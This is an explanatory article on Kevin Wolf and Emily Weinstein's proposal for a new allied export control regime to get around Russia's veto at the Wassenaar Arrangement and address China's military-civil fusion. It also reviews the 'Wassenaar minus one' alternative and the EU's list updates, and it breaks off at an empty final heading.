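# Kevin Wolf's proposal for a new export control regime beyond the Wassenaar Arrangement

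## How countries coordinate export controls, and why one member can block Wassenaar

An export control is a government rule that bans the export of certain goods, software or technical knowledge, or requires permission for it. Many controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Supplier countries try to agree on what to control, because one country's rule achieves little if the buyer can order the same thing from another. For conventional arms and dual-use items, they do this mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its 42 member states, which include the United States and Russia, make decisions by consensus.

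Kevin Wolf, an American trade lawyer who used to run US export control policy, argues that the United States and like-minded allies need an additional body of this kind, known as a "regime". He and Emily Weinstein set out the proposal in the trade journal WorldECR (2022), about three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their reasons were that Russia can veto decisions in the regimes that include it, and that no existing regime has a mandate to deal with China's use of commercial technology for strategic ends.

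Wolf was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from 2010 to 2017. By 2022 he was a partner at the law firm Akin and a non-resident fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, where Weinstein was then a research fellow. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2024) says that he speaks only for himself and that he is counsel to many US companies. His work for these companies is slightly relevant because a control that several countries share puts the companies' foreign competitors under the same limits, and in WorldECR Wolf and Weinstein give this as one reason for industry to support their idea.

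### What triggers a control

Take a chipmaking tool, say a machine that etches circuit patterns into silicon wafers. A government can control its export in three ways.

A list-based control depends on the item being exported. The government publishes a list of items with technical thresholds, and an exporter whose item meets them needs a license for the destinations the rule covers, whoever the customer is. An end-use control depends on what the customer will do with the item. For example, an older etching tool that appears on no list still needs a license if it is going to a factory that makes advanced chips. An end-user control depends on who the customer is. The United States keeps an Entity List of named companies and organizations, and exporters may need a license to send them items that other customers could buy without one.

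The United States also restricts some services, so an American engineer may need permission to keep a foreign-made tool running in a Chinese factory.

In the summer of 2023, Japan and the Netherlands, which together with the United States make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, each added specific machines to its control list. As of May 2024, according to Wolf, neither had added end-use, end-user or service controls to match the American ones. A US company could therefore be barred from selling an unlisted tool to an advanced Chinese chip factory while a Japanese competitor remained free to sell one.

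### From CoCom to four regimes

*Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for the US Congress, traces the first peacetime system to January 1950. By then the United States and eight European countries had agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, with Britain and France leading the talks. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, grew to 17 members: most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and members carried out its decisions through their own laws. The United States did not publicly acknowledge it until 1953. CoCom never published its lists, so scholars had to reconstruct them by comparing members' national lists.

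CoCom's members also reviewed individual sales together. A government that wanted to ship certain highly controlled items to a communist country had to request an exception, and all the other members had to agree, so a single objection stopped the sale. Its partners noticed that the United States both requested the most exceptions and cast the most vetoes. Members also could not license a sale that another member had already refused.

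After the Soviet collapse, many allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. Its members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ended on March 31, 1994. Three narrower regimes already existed by then, all concerned with weapons of mass destruction or missiles. Wassenaar became the fourth in 1996, with Russia among its 33 founding members.

| Regime | Began | What it covers | Russia a member? |
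|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear material and related technology | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons and related materials | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and related technology | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use items | Yes |

Some officials count five regimes because they treat the Zangger Committee, another nuclear body, as separate from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. None of the regimes formally targets a country. However, participants in the Australia Group, the only regime without Russia, discussed chemical and biological proliferation concerns involving Russia, Iran and North Korea at their 2026 meeting. Russia would be unlikely to agree to that agenda item in a regime where it was a member.

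Wassenaar kept CoCom's rule that members must agree unanimously before changing the control lists. CoCom's members were mostly military allies with a common adversary, whereas Wassenaar's founders admitted the former adversary. They also dropped CoCom's joint review of sales, so a Wassenaar member can no longer block another member's export, though it can still block a new entry on the common list.

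### How an item reaches the Wassenaar list

A member that wants to add a new kind of chipmaking tool takes its proposal to the Experts Group, the technical body that deals with the control lists. The group can only make recommendations, and the Plenary decides. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the Plenary brings together representatives of all 42 members and normally meets once a year, usually in December.

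The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the Initial Elements, requires the consensus of all members for every decision at the Plenary and provides no majority vote (*Basic Documents*, 2015). A single country can therefore block any proposal, as the Arms Control Association notes in a fact sheet on the regime. Even without a veto, the calendar causes delays. In *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch write that adding a technology can take up to three years.

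If the Plenary agrees, the new tool goes on the common list, but exporters don't have to do anything yet. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's secretariat, decisions bind members politically, and each government applies controls through its own law. The European Union, for instance, keeps a common list for its member states. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) covers an update, announced in September 2026, that aligned this list with decisions made by Wassenaar and two other regimes in 2025. Members also differ on the status of the Wassenaar list. A footnote to the 2014 version of the founding text records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a reference list, meant to help in selecting goods.

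The last step is licensing a particular sale, which each government decides for itself. Officials may weigh the destination, the situation in the region, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer and the buyer's stated use for it. A member is free to approve a sale that another has refused. For the more sensitive dual-use items, the Wassenaar Arrangement's rules then require it to notify the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, if the two transactions are essentially identical and the refusal came within the previous three years.

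Russia's veto therefore applies only when members decide what goes on the common list. Russia cannot make another member grant a license. It also cannot stop members from controlling unlisted items under their own laws, as several have done since 2024.

Members keep their deliberations confidential, so it is difficult to establish how often Russia has used its veto. Wolf dates the start of the breakdown to 2021 and blames "Russia and others", so it is unclear how much would change if Russia alone were gone. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes the failure of several list additions to a Russian veto, but also finds that the regimes still manage incremental updates. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) supports the latter finding. In 2025 members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying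 equipment and ceramic composites, among others, and removed certain temperature sensors that they no longer considered militarily significant. The chair named no chipmaking or quantum computing item, although his list of changes was not exhaustive. The regime can still update its lists, but it seems to have trouble adding items that Russia has a reason to oppose.

### Why the other members cannot expel Russia

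Wassenaar's founding text sets out criteria for new members and requires consensus to admit them, but it contains no procedure for suspending or removing a state. Removal would have to be an ordinary decision, which requires the agreement of all 42 members, including the one the others wanted to remove. Adding an expulsion clause first would also require that member's agreement, because members amend the text by consensus too.

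Wolf and Weinstein stress in WorldECR that Russia keeps its seat even after invading Ukraine, a fellow member since Wassenaar began. In 2022 Russia was also chairing the Missile Technology Control Regime. In the CSIS piece, Junusova and Reinsch see no prospect of Russia leaving voluntarily, because membership gives it status and lets it block proposals that could harm its interests. They add that trying to push Russia out could alienate other members and lead several states to leave instead of one. International bodies rarely expel members. Junusova and Reinsch cite as a precedent the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

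### A regime that targets no country

Wolf and Weinstein object to Wassenaar's purpose as well as Russia's membership. In 1996, Wassenaar's members pledged that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and that it would not impede genuine civilian trade. This was a deliberate break with CoCom, which existed to restrict exports to one bloc. The pledge is a problem for governments worried about China, which is not a member. Wassenaar can list a chipmaking tool because the tool contributes to military capability, but it has no mandate to list the tool just to keep it from China.

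The line is somewhat less strict than it looks. The same founding text provides for closer cooperation to keep a state from acquiring arms and sensitive dual-use items for military use when its behavior becomes "a cause for serious concern" to the members. Casey cites a 1996 speech by Lynn Davis, then a senior State Department official, who said that all the participating countries had national policies against such transfers to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that Washington insisted on this as a condition of membership. In practice, members could single out countries when they all agreed on which ones. They have no such agreement about China, or about Russia, which is itself a member.

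### Controls outside the regimes

Wolf classifies export controls by how many countries support them. He calls a control multilateral if it comes from a consensus decision in one of the four regimes. Plurilateral controls are imposed by like-minded countries with some coordination, outside or alongside the regimes, as the coalition against Russia did in 2022. Unilateral controls are imposed only by the United States. These terms are not always used consistently. CoCom had "Multilateral" in its name, but Casey notes that specialists would now call it plurilateral, and Wolf has used both adjectives for the regime he proposes.

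Wolf also separates controls by their connection to weapons. A "classical" control covers an item with an identifiable relationship to making or using a conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. His example is a radiation-hardened chip that a missile needs to function. The supercomputer used to design the missile is one step further removed, the chips in that computer are two steps, and the machines that make those chips are three. Newer US controls on China cover these more distant items. He says allied laws are largely limited to classical controls, which is one reason allies have found the American rules hard to copy.

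The United States can extend its export controls abroad without waiting for an ally to change its law. A country's export rules ordinarily apply to items that leave its territory. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from the Cold War, extends US controls to certain items that foreign companies make abroad using US technology or software, or using equipment that is itself a product of such technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers dual-use controls, decides which items, buyers and destinations the rule covers.

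A Taiwanese foundry making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, can need a US license even if no American firm takes part in the sale and the chips contain no American components. Since BIS widened the foreign direct product rule in 2020, using production equipment built with US technology has been enough to require one. Wolf says every semiconductor in the world is made partly with such equipment, so the rule could potentially apply to chips made anywhere. By May 2024 he had counted ten such rules, covering various destinations, companies and uses. He expects them to become less effective over time as foreign manufacturers redesign their products and factories to avoid American content, software and tools.

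## Wolf and Weinstein's case for an additional regime

Wolf argued for controls outside the four regimes well before Russia invaded Ukraine, but at first he did not want a new body to coordinate them. In August 2020 he published a commentary with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His law firm, Akin Gump, summarized his reasoning in *Center for a New American Security Publishes Kevin Wolf Article* (2020). Wolf argued that a US-only control works if the item gives a military or intelligence advantage that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. Otherwise, he said, the control encourages companies to develop and make the item abroad, so the country of concern still gets it and American industry suffers. Export Compliance Daily's *Experts Argue for More Effective, Multilateral US Export Controls* (2020) reports that when regimes are slow, he would give the process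 more resources or "add plurilateral efforts" among the countries able to make the item.

A year later, in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2021) listed seven problems that the regimes had no mandate to address, including supply chain security and the theft of intellectual property. But he told the commission, which advises Congress, that he was not suggesting a new regime. No single group of countries makes all the technologies of concern, so he preferred separate working groups for semiconductors, aerospace, biotechnology and so on.

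Eight months after that testimony, he and Weinstein called for one new regime. Their worries about China were much the same as before, but dozens of governments had now restricted exports to Russia without any regime requiring it. In their article "COCOM's daughter?", they argued that these governments should write the new practice into law and give it a permanent structure before the urgency faded.

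### Two separate grounds

The first reason is Russia's veto, which it can use in three of the four regimes, even against controls clearly within their mandates. Wolf and Weinstein expected this to get worse because Russia and its allies create many of the proliferation problems the regimes exist to address. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* also judged that Russia was unlikely to join the West in revising the Wassenaar list.

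It is less clear how badly the veto had already damaged the regimes. Wolf and Weinstein note that the first Trump administration persuaded the regimes' members to control 37 emerging technologies. In September 2021, Wolf still thought the system for weapons-related items had generally worked well for about 30 years, and he blamed the pandemic for recent delays. He later dated Wassenaar's breakdown to that year.

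The second ground is the regimes' mandates. Wolf and Weinstein name four problems that fall outside them:

- China's effort to gain economic dominance in key technologies, where it becomes a security threat
- the resilience of allied supply chains
- the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights
- military-civil fusion, meaning Chinese and Russian policies of drawing on civilian technology to strengthen their defense industries

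Most allies' laws carried over the same limits, so their governments had little power to restrict exports of unlisted items to a particular country or company unless weapons of mass destruction or an arms embargo were involved.

Removing Russia would solve only the first problem. Wolf points out that members of the Australia Group, which Russia does not belong to, have recently agreed on controls for DNA synthesis software, peptide synthesizers and novichok nerve agents. But they cannot list DNA sequencers on the grounds that police use them to abuse human rights, because the group deals only with chemical and biological weapons. Similarly, a Wassenaar Arrangement without Russia could add chipmaking tools that contribute to weapons, but its members would still have pledged not to direct it against any state.

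### What the new regime would do

Members would decide together which items, end uses and end users to control. A proposed control would qualify if it served a traditional aim that Russia and its allies prevent an existing regime from pursuing. It would also qualify if it addressed one of the four newer problems and coordinated export controls could help.

Wolf and Weinstein thought that tackling all the newer problems at once would probably fail, because governments had too few staff and would divide differently over each technology. They proposed beginning with a common document in which willing allies described what they were already doing about Russia. Those allies would then write a charter similar to that of the export control working group in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum that began work in 2021. Pacific allies, who had no seat in that group, would take part.

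Next, members would quickly agree on one new control as a proof of concept. Wolf and Weinstein suggested restricting unlisted items going to military users in countries under arms embargoes. Wolf sketched such a rule in *Written evidence submitted by Kevin J. Wolf*, for a British parliamentary session in December 2022. It would forbid unlicensed exports to Russia, Belarus, China and other embargoed countries when the exporter knows that the item is for a military end use. The United States and Britain already had slightly different versions, so this would be a modest step for them. The rule would also be a weak response to military-civil fusion, which blurs the distinction between civilian and military customers that exporters would have to draw.

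To join, a government would need legal authority to control items outside the regime lists and to target particular countries, buyers and uses. It would also have to hire more technical experts, align its licensing policies with those of other members and coordinate enforcement. Wolf considered CoCom's rule that members approve each other's licenses impractical and did not want to bring it back. A member could therefore grant a license that another would refuse, though the shared policies should make this less common.

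Members would get two main benefits. They would work to remove most export control barriers to trade among their companies, and most US extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to exports from their territory. The United States had already given partners the second benefit under the Russia controls. A Japanese toolmaker, for instance, would mostly be subject to Japanese rules instead of having to work out whether American rules also covered its machine.

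The existing regimes would continue. Wolf and Weinstein regard them as the foundation of their members' national controls and as useful forums for diplomacy. They leave open some basic questions about the new regime, including its founding members and its voting rule. If it required consensus, each member would have the same kind of veto that Russia has at Wassenaar, and the regime would depend on its members staying like-minded.

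### One chipmaking tool, three buyers

To see how the test might work, suppose a manufacturer introduces a model of the etching machine from the previous section for making the most advanced chips. Under Wassenaar's criteria, a dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing or producing military capabilities. Members also consider whether countries outside Wassenaar sell the item and whether it can be clearly defined. If the main supplier countries agree that the machine qualifies but Russia blocks the control, the control would qualify for the new regime on the first ground, and each member would add the machine to its national list. Wassenaar could have adopted the same control if Russia had not blocked it.

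An older etching machine, used in ordinary chip factories around the world, would probably not meet Wassenaar's criteria for control even if Russia left. But a Chinese factory might want it for making advanced chips that the military could use. Members would control this sale under the second ground, as a response to military-civil fusion. They would leave the machine off their lists and adopt a shared end-use control, which would cover Japanese and Dutch suppliers as well as American ones.

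The same older machine might go to a subsidized Chinese factory that makes cheap chips for cars. The factory has no known military customer, but allied governments fear that their own industries will come to depend on it. This sale could also qualify on the second ground, as a matter of economic dominance or supply chain resilience. However, the same reasoning could cover many industrial exports. Wolf told Congress in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* (2023) that the US chip controls of October 2022 were not designed to affect older types of chips. He and Weinstein had asked in 2022 whether any export control could make supply chains more resilient, or whether governments could do this only through investment controls and incentives to produce at home.

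### The coalition against Russia as a precedent

In the same testimony, in May 2023, Wolf called the 38-country coalition against Russia "effectively a fifth export control regime". Its members went beyond what Wassenaar requires. They agreed on a common policy of denying licenses for controlled items, where each government had previously used its own discretion. They also restricted items that only the United States had controlled before, and European governments were the first to control some others.

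Weinstein (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cites a 95.9 percent fall in the value of US exports to Russia in the categories that newly required a license, between late February and July 1, 2022, compared with the same period a year earlier. This figure comes from the US official in charge of the controls and covers only American exports, so it does not measure the allies' contribution. Wolf told Parliament that the controls were "extremely effective" but said he was relying on impressions and experience. Investigators were still finding Western components in Russian weapons. Wolf replied that companies had shipped most such parts legally before the invasion, and that many distributors operated in countries with no controls of their own.

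The coalition is also weaker evidence of legal change than Wolf and Weinstein first suggested. In 2022 they wrote that the allies had proven they could amend their export control laws. But in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, an excerpt from Senate testimony of February 2023, Wolf says that European countries and most other allies had to "shoehorn" the new controls into their sanctions laws. Their export control laws generally gave them no authority to act outside the regimes, even in response to an invasion. These governments could use sanctions laws against Russia, but they may not be able to use them for routine controls on chipmaking equipment.

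Weinstein told the commission in August 2022 that taking an approach to China similar to the one used with Russia would produce "vastly different results". China makes far more of its own technology than Russia does, and many global supply chains run through it. She thought the same kind of joint response was unlikely unless China invaded Taiwan.

She still wanted governments to formalize the coalition and include Taiwan because it is central to chip manufacturing. If a regime already existed when a crisis came, its members could share information and act quickly instead of having to assemble a coalition first. This is a good argument for preparing laws and contacts in advance. It is less persuasive as an argument that allies would restrict exports of commercial technology to China in peacetime, which most of the second ground requires.

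More relevant to that question is the chip equipment deal that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were reportedly close to concluding in early 2023. Wolf thought it was probably the first time since the Cold War that allies had agreed, outside the regimes and without an invasion prompting them, to control specific items against a particular country. But the deal involved only three governments and didn't require a new regime.

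### From missiles to AI chips

Wolf and Weinstein said little about AI in 2022. They cited earlier CSET work on democratic cooperation over AI and asked what governments should control to prevent abuses involving facial and voice recognition. On an event page, CSET described the regime more broadly as a way to address emerging technologies, with significant implications for joint action on China.

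In his 2024 testimony, Wolf added AI to the chain he traces from missiles back to supercomputers, chips and chipmaking machines. Developers need advanced chips to create AI functions that could help a weapon react faster, which is another reason to control chips. The chain also extends to the parts needed to build the chipmaking machines and the engineers who keep them running. Wolf summarizes this as controlling the thing that makes the thing that makes the thing. The US rules cover every stage, and BIS also restricts the Chinese companies that support the work.

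Many of the AI-related controls would therefore enter the new regime on the second ground. Some chips might qualify on the first ground, because Wolf believes Wassenaar would probably have listed several newer technologies if Russia and other members had not objected.

The main difficulty with the chain is deciding where to stop, because each step away from the missile brings in more civilian users and makes the military contribution harder to trace. Wolf accepts that regulating everything would be impossible and counterproductive, and says the rules focus on technologies critical to a military advantage. That focus reduces the number of technologies to consider, but members would still have to agree on how far back along the chain to go.

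Wolf's argument for allied controls is stronger for chips and the machines that make them than for AI software. In 2023 he asked how the United States could write a foreign direct product rule for AI software, datasets or algorithms where it controls no chokepoint, and he used this difficulty to argue for controls by allies. But a group of allies would face a similar problem if people outside the group could write equivalent software.

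### Security or protectionism?

Wolf and Weinstein insist that the new regime must not become a tool of protectionism. They admit that it will be difficult to tell when a control on ordinary commercial goods is protectionist, but think it possible if the regime has a clear mandate. This doesn't settle much, because a central part of that mandate, how to distinguish a legitimate response to another country's economic strategy from trade protectionism, is among their questions for further study.

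Wolf's position became broader over time. In his 2020 CNAS commentary, *Export Controls Will Become More Effective When They Include Plurilateral Controls*, he said that effective security controls must focus on weapons, items needed to make or use them, and items that give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. In 2021 he noted that governments had deliberately kept economic aims out of multilateral export control discussions, but argued that the United States should start to consider shared economic interests and persuade its allies to do the same. In 2023 he proposed ten standards for allied export control systems, one of which would bar controls with "purely" protectionist aims. A control with both security and commercial motives could still pass, and such controls are the most likely to cause disputes.

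Allied consent might provide a practical check. In 2024 Wolf argued that no ally would adopt a control just to help American industry. Chorzempa (2020), an economist writing for the same CNAS project as Wolf, had similarly warned that other countries were unlikely to share the goal of holding back China's technology in general, or to support disguised industrial policy. This check should work reasonably well for the advanced etching machine, since Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would lose sales along with American ones. It works less well for the cheap car chips, because members whose chipmakers compete with the same Chinese factory might all support the control for commercial reasons.

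### How the proposal changed by 2024

By early 2023 Wolf had heard general support for the idea, along with nine arguments against it. Some reflected allies' economic concerns, while others were about whether a new body was practical. Critics said that officials had no time to build one and that no country had a clear idea of which technologies it would cover or who its founding members would be. Some expected any consensus to fade and preferred temporary groups for each technology and country, which is close to what Wolf had recommended in 2021. Wolf accepted that the objections were valid but thought they could be overcome, and said that he and Weinstein would address them in future work.

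He also began to put more weight on the diplomacy this would require. In May 2023 he asked Congress to fund a senior position, such as a special envoy, to work full time on turning his recommendations into rules. He described the job in more detail in 2024. The envoy would report to the White House and travel between allied countries to hear their concerns and explain the security case for each control. The envoy would also help allies draft new legal powers and publish regular comparisons of their laws, so that companies could see where the rules differed. BIS and the State Department would keep their existing responsibilities.

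In May 2023 Wolf urged the administration to agree with allies that year on standards for the legal powers and resources that their export control agencies needed. Progress was slow, and in May 2024 he made the same recommendation with the date moved to 2024.

By then he would also accept a looser structure. Several Wassenaar members had begun to adopt similar controls separately, and Wolf told the commission that even an "ad hoc plurilateral regime" of Wassenaar members would serve the allies' common security. He thought most allies would probably find this legally and politically easier than founding a new organization. But he noted that these controls stayed within Wassenaar's mandate. They avoid Russia's veto but don't give the allies a shared basis for dealing with the problems in the second ground, and Wolf continued to recommend a new regime for those.

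## The alternative of coordinating around Russia without a new body

Some people accept Wolf's account of Russia's veto but doubt that getting around it requires a new organization. Since 2023, several Wassenaar members have put controls that Russia opposed into their own laws, and in 2025 the EU began doing this for all 27 member states. Wolf welcomes this practice, which officials and analysts call "Wassenaar minus one", but does not think it is enough.

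### Objections to founding a regime

In the CSIS piece, Junusova and Reinsch report that experts consider a new international institution impractical for most governments. Many countries rely on Wassenaar's dual-use list, so dissolving the arrangement could undermine their domestic laws. The list also influences governments outside the 42 members, such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which have adopted similar controls. Wassenaar also includes India and Turkey, which might not join a smaller group built around US allies.

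Most of this argument applies to replacing Wassenaar, which Wolf and Weinstein do not propose. The CSIS piece's other objection, that European allies fear a new body would explicitly target China, is harder to answer. Such a body could look like a provocation and endanger their trade and investment there. But the 2022 article's second reason for a new regime is largely about China, so a regime that did not address China would lose much of its purpose.

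Vaughan and Feng (2022), then master's students at Johns Hopkins University, use CoCom's history to make a similar point in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*. Many US allies depended more on Soviet trade than the United States did, and as the threat from Moscow seemed to fade, Washington had to accept large cuts to the list of exports it wanted to restrict. China is much more integrated into world trade than the Soviet Union was and less directly threatens many of these allies, so Vaughan and Feng expected a new regime to have less support than CoCom and milder restrictions. But their argument also applies to informal coordination, because a government that would not restrict sales to China as a member of a regime is unlikely to do so outside one.

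Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, wanted to replace the existing model with small groups of countries, each made up of those that could produce a particular technology, such as advanced AI or biotechnology. Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't 'Adapt' to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* covers her remarks to a BIS advisory committee in November 2022. Her proposed groups resemble the working groups that Wolf recommended in 2021. But Tobin also wanted to stop certain technologies from going to China at all, because military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell whom a Chinese customer works for. Governments that think a China regime is too provocative would probably find a ban no easier to accept.

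According to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, proposals for alternatives to the existing regimes had made little progress by June 2026. They take this, and the fact that the regimes still function, as evidence that the regimes have a unique role. The lack of progress could also mean that governments find a new regime too difficult to set up, even if they would benefit from one.

### What Wassenaar has adopted since 2021

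Like Wolf, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, describes a breakdown at Wassenaar. Its analysis, covered in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, describes a collapse of consensus. Yet the members agreed on changes to the lists every year from 2021 to 2025. The United States was still putting the December 2021 changes into its own rules 14 months later, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) shows.

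Wassenaar Arrangement members adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor in 2022, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) lists new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders for high-performance 3D printers. For 2025, the chair listed updates, clarifications and removals, but no new controls. The Arrangement planned to hold its next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, and the outcome did not appear to be public by December 5.

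Russia therefore seems to have blocked items selectively. In 2024 it accepted a control connected with metal 3D printing, although several members had to control the printers themselves through national law. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2024 yearbook, Brockmann and Héau write that Russia reportedly blocked US proposals on certain quantum technologies. The Dutch trade minister expected Russia to block a proposal on advanced chipmaking equipment too. Brockmann and Héau also blame rapid technological change, because an entry can be partly out of date before members agree on it. This problem would remain if Russia left.

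Much of the public evidence about the veto is secondhand, and some of it comes from Wolf. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) repeats reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies at Wassenaar, citing his Senate testimony of February 2023. In a later memorandum on its 2025 list update, the European Commission (2025) wrote on its own authority that the regimes had made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behavior made agreement difficult. This is better evidence because the Commission hears from governments that attend the meetings, but the memorandum doesn't identify the proposals that failed.

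### The Australia Group without Russia

Wolf uses the Australia Group to show what like-minded countries can do without Russia. He told the commission in 2024 that the group was the only regime to have materially changed its controls in recent years, and he attributed this to the absence of Russia and China.

The contrast between the Australia Group, which excludes Russia, and the other regimes is less sharp than Wolf suggests. In 2023, according to Brockmann and Héau, the Australia Group added one chemical, dipropylamine, to its list of weapons precursors and set a minimum detection limit for the toxic gas monitors it controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia, added controls that year related to new ways of producing heavy water, a material used in some nuclear reactors. All four regimes made at least limited updates. The Australia Group's advantage is clearer in routine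 business and for emerging technologies, such as the DNA synthesis software that Wolf mentions. Russia prevented agreement on future chairs and public statements in the regimes it belongs to, and Brazil chaired both the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2023 because Russia would accept so few countries as chair.

The Australia Group also has an easier subject, since two widely supported treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons. The Australia Group (2026) reports that all participants reaffirmed their commitment to countering the spread of these weapons at their June plenary. The group includes 42 countries and the EU, which makes it about as large as Wassenaar, and it also works by consensus. This suggests that a large group can reach agreement when its members share an aim, but it does not show that the same governments would agree about selling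 chipmaking equipment to China, where their commercial interests differ and no treaty sets a common standard.

### How Wassenaar minus one works

Suppose most countries in Wassenaar's Experts Group agree on the technical thresholds for controlling a new etching machine, but Russia objects. Like-minded members then agree informally that the control is justified and that Wassenaar would have adopted it if Russia had not objected. Each government adds the machine to its own national list, if its law allows, and decides for itself which exports to license.

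The practice still depends on Wassenaar for the technical discussion. In May 2024, Wolf listed 12 kinds of items that members had begun to control in this way, including quantum computers and their cooling systems, 3D printers for metal parts, chipmaking equipment, and chips for machine learning. Each country had adopted some or all of these controls.

The Commission's white paper shows that Spain adopted a list covering quantum computing and 3D printing on May 31, 2023, and that the Netherlands followed with chipmaking equipment on June 23. Wolf dates the start of these controls to spring 2024, and the CSIS timeline starts with France on February 2 of that year. Wolf puts the Spanish controls in March 2024, while CSIS records stricter Spanish rules on August 1, 2024. These may be changes to the 2023 list.

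For Japan, Wolf gives April 2024 and CSIS gives September 8. Wolf links to the Japanese government's public comment site, so he was probably describing a draft. He also dates the French controls to March instead of February, perhaps counting from when they took effect. According to the dates in the white paper, the practice began about a year after Wolf and Weinstein's article, before most governments had discussed it publicly.

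### The American license exception

On September 6, 2024, the United States issued a rule expanding its own controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment and 3D printing. The rule also covered the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips, and included a license exception for countries with equivalent controls. At first, nine European countries, Japan and Australia qualified. The exception covered 24 technologies, but not every country qualified for all of them.

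Eligibility therefore works item by item. If a country controls quantum computers but not metal 3D printers, an American company can send it a quantum computer under the exception but needs a license to send it a printer. The country can end that requirement by adding printers to its list. Russia has no say in this, and countries don't have to agree on a whole package before they benefit.

Wolf had suggested something very similar in May 2024, that the United States require licenses even for close allies until they adopted the same controls. It was one of about a dozen ideas for encouraging allies, and he said most of them were probably bad.

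Wolf and Weinstein promised members of their regime fewer barriers when trading with one another, and the exception provides part of that benefit. Junusova and Reinsch say that experts see this kind of licensing as the future of export controls, and that the current system already works as a de facto regime. However, the United States alone decides which foreign controls count as equivalent, so its partners have less influence than they would as members of a regime. Junusova and Reinsch also warn that the United States may return to applying its own rules abroad if partners do not adopt matching controls.

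### How the EU got around the veto

The EU had a particular problem because its law tied the common list of dual-use items to decisions in the regimes. When Russia blocked an item at Wassenaar, it also kept that item off the EU list. In the white paper, the Commission said the EU could add uniform controls of its own only in very limited areas, such as cyber-surveillance.

Individual member states could adopt national lists. Under a 2021 regulation, the Commission published these lists together, and other members could apply the controls to their own exporters. It published the first compilation in October 2023 and found serious weaknesses within months. Governments did not have to consult each other before adopting a list, and nobody could be sure which other countries were applying its controls. Most members applied the compiled controls, or planned to, by notifying exporters individually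 and privately. Some had no legal basis for adopting national lists.

National controls were also easy to avoid because they did not apply to trade within the EU. If Spain's controls stopped a company from sending a machine to a buyer outside the EU, the company could sell it to a customer in a member state without the same control, and that customer could export it legally.

Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that EU ministers promised in May 2024 to work on bringing controls blocked by Russia into EU law. They asked for more analysis of an act that would add such items temporarily. The Commission used a simpler solution in 2025. On May 23, the member states told it that they had all accepted further commitments, including as members of Wassenaar. According to the preamble of the European Commission's *EU list of dual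 use items (Annex 1)* (2025), the list has to keep up with commitments that member states accept as members of the regimes. EU governments could therefore commit to controlling an item even if Russia stopped the Plenary from adopting it.

The Commission adopted the new list on September 8, 2025. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) confirms that the list includes items that EU governments had endorsed but regime members could not unanimously agree on. The Parliament and the member states had two months to object, and it took effect in mid-November, almost 22 months after the white paper. The list applies even in Cyprus, which does not belong to Wassenaar.

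The Commission did the same in 2026. The Brussels Times reports that the September update also included commitments EU members had accepted within Wassenaar. The new entries include certain advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks that manufacturers use to print the finest circuit patterns. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports that others cover tools for depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium on chips. The update took effect on November 20, 2026.

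### How closely the lists match

European lists match much better than they did when Wolf complained about them in May 2024. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, that had adopted national lists on emerging technologies, and notes that these lists may differ. All EU countries now share one text for the items added in 2025 and 2026. Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls* reports that Britain adopted the EU's own additions in November 2025.

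It is harder to tell how well the European list matches those of Japan, Australia and the United States. The license exception showed some overlap in September 2024, but also gaps, since countries qualified for different items. South Korea and Taiwan, two of the most important chip producers, were not among the first 11 countries to qualify.

Under Wassenaar minus one, countries with identical control lists could still make different licensing decisions, because the approach does not include the shared licensing policies that Wolf and Weinstein want in their regime.

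### Wolf's reply

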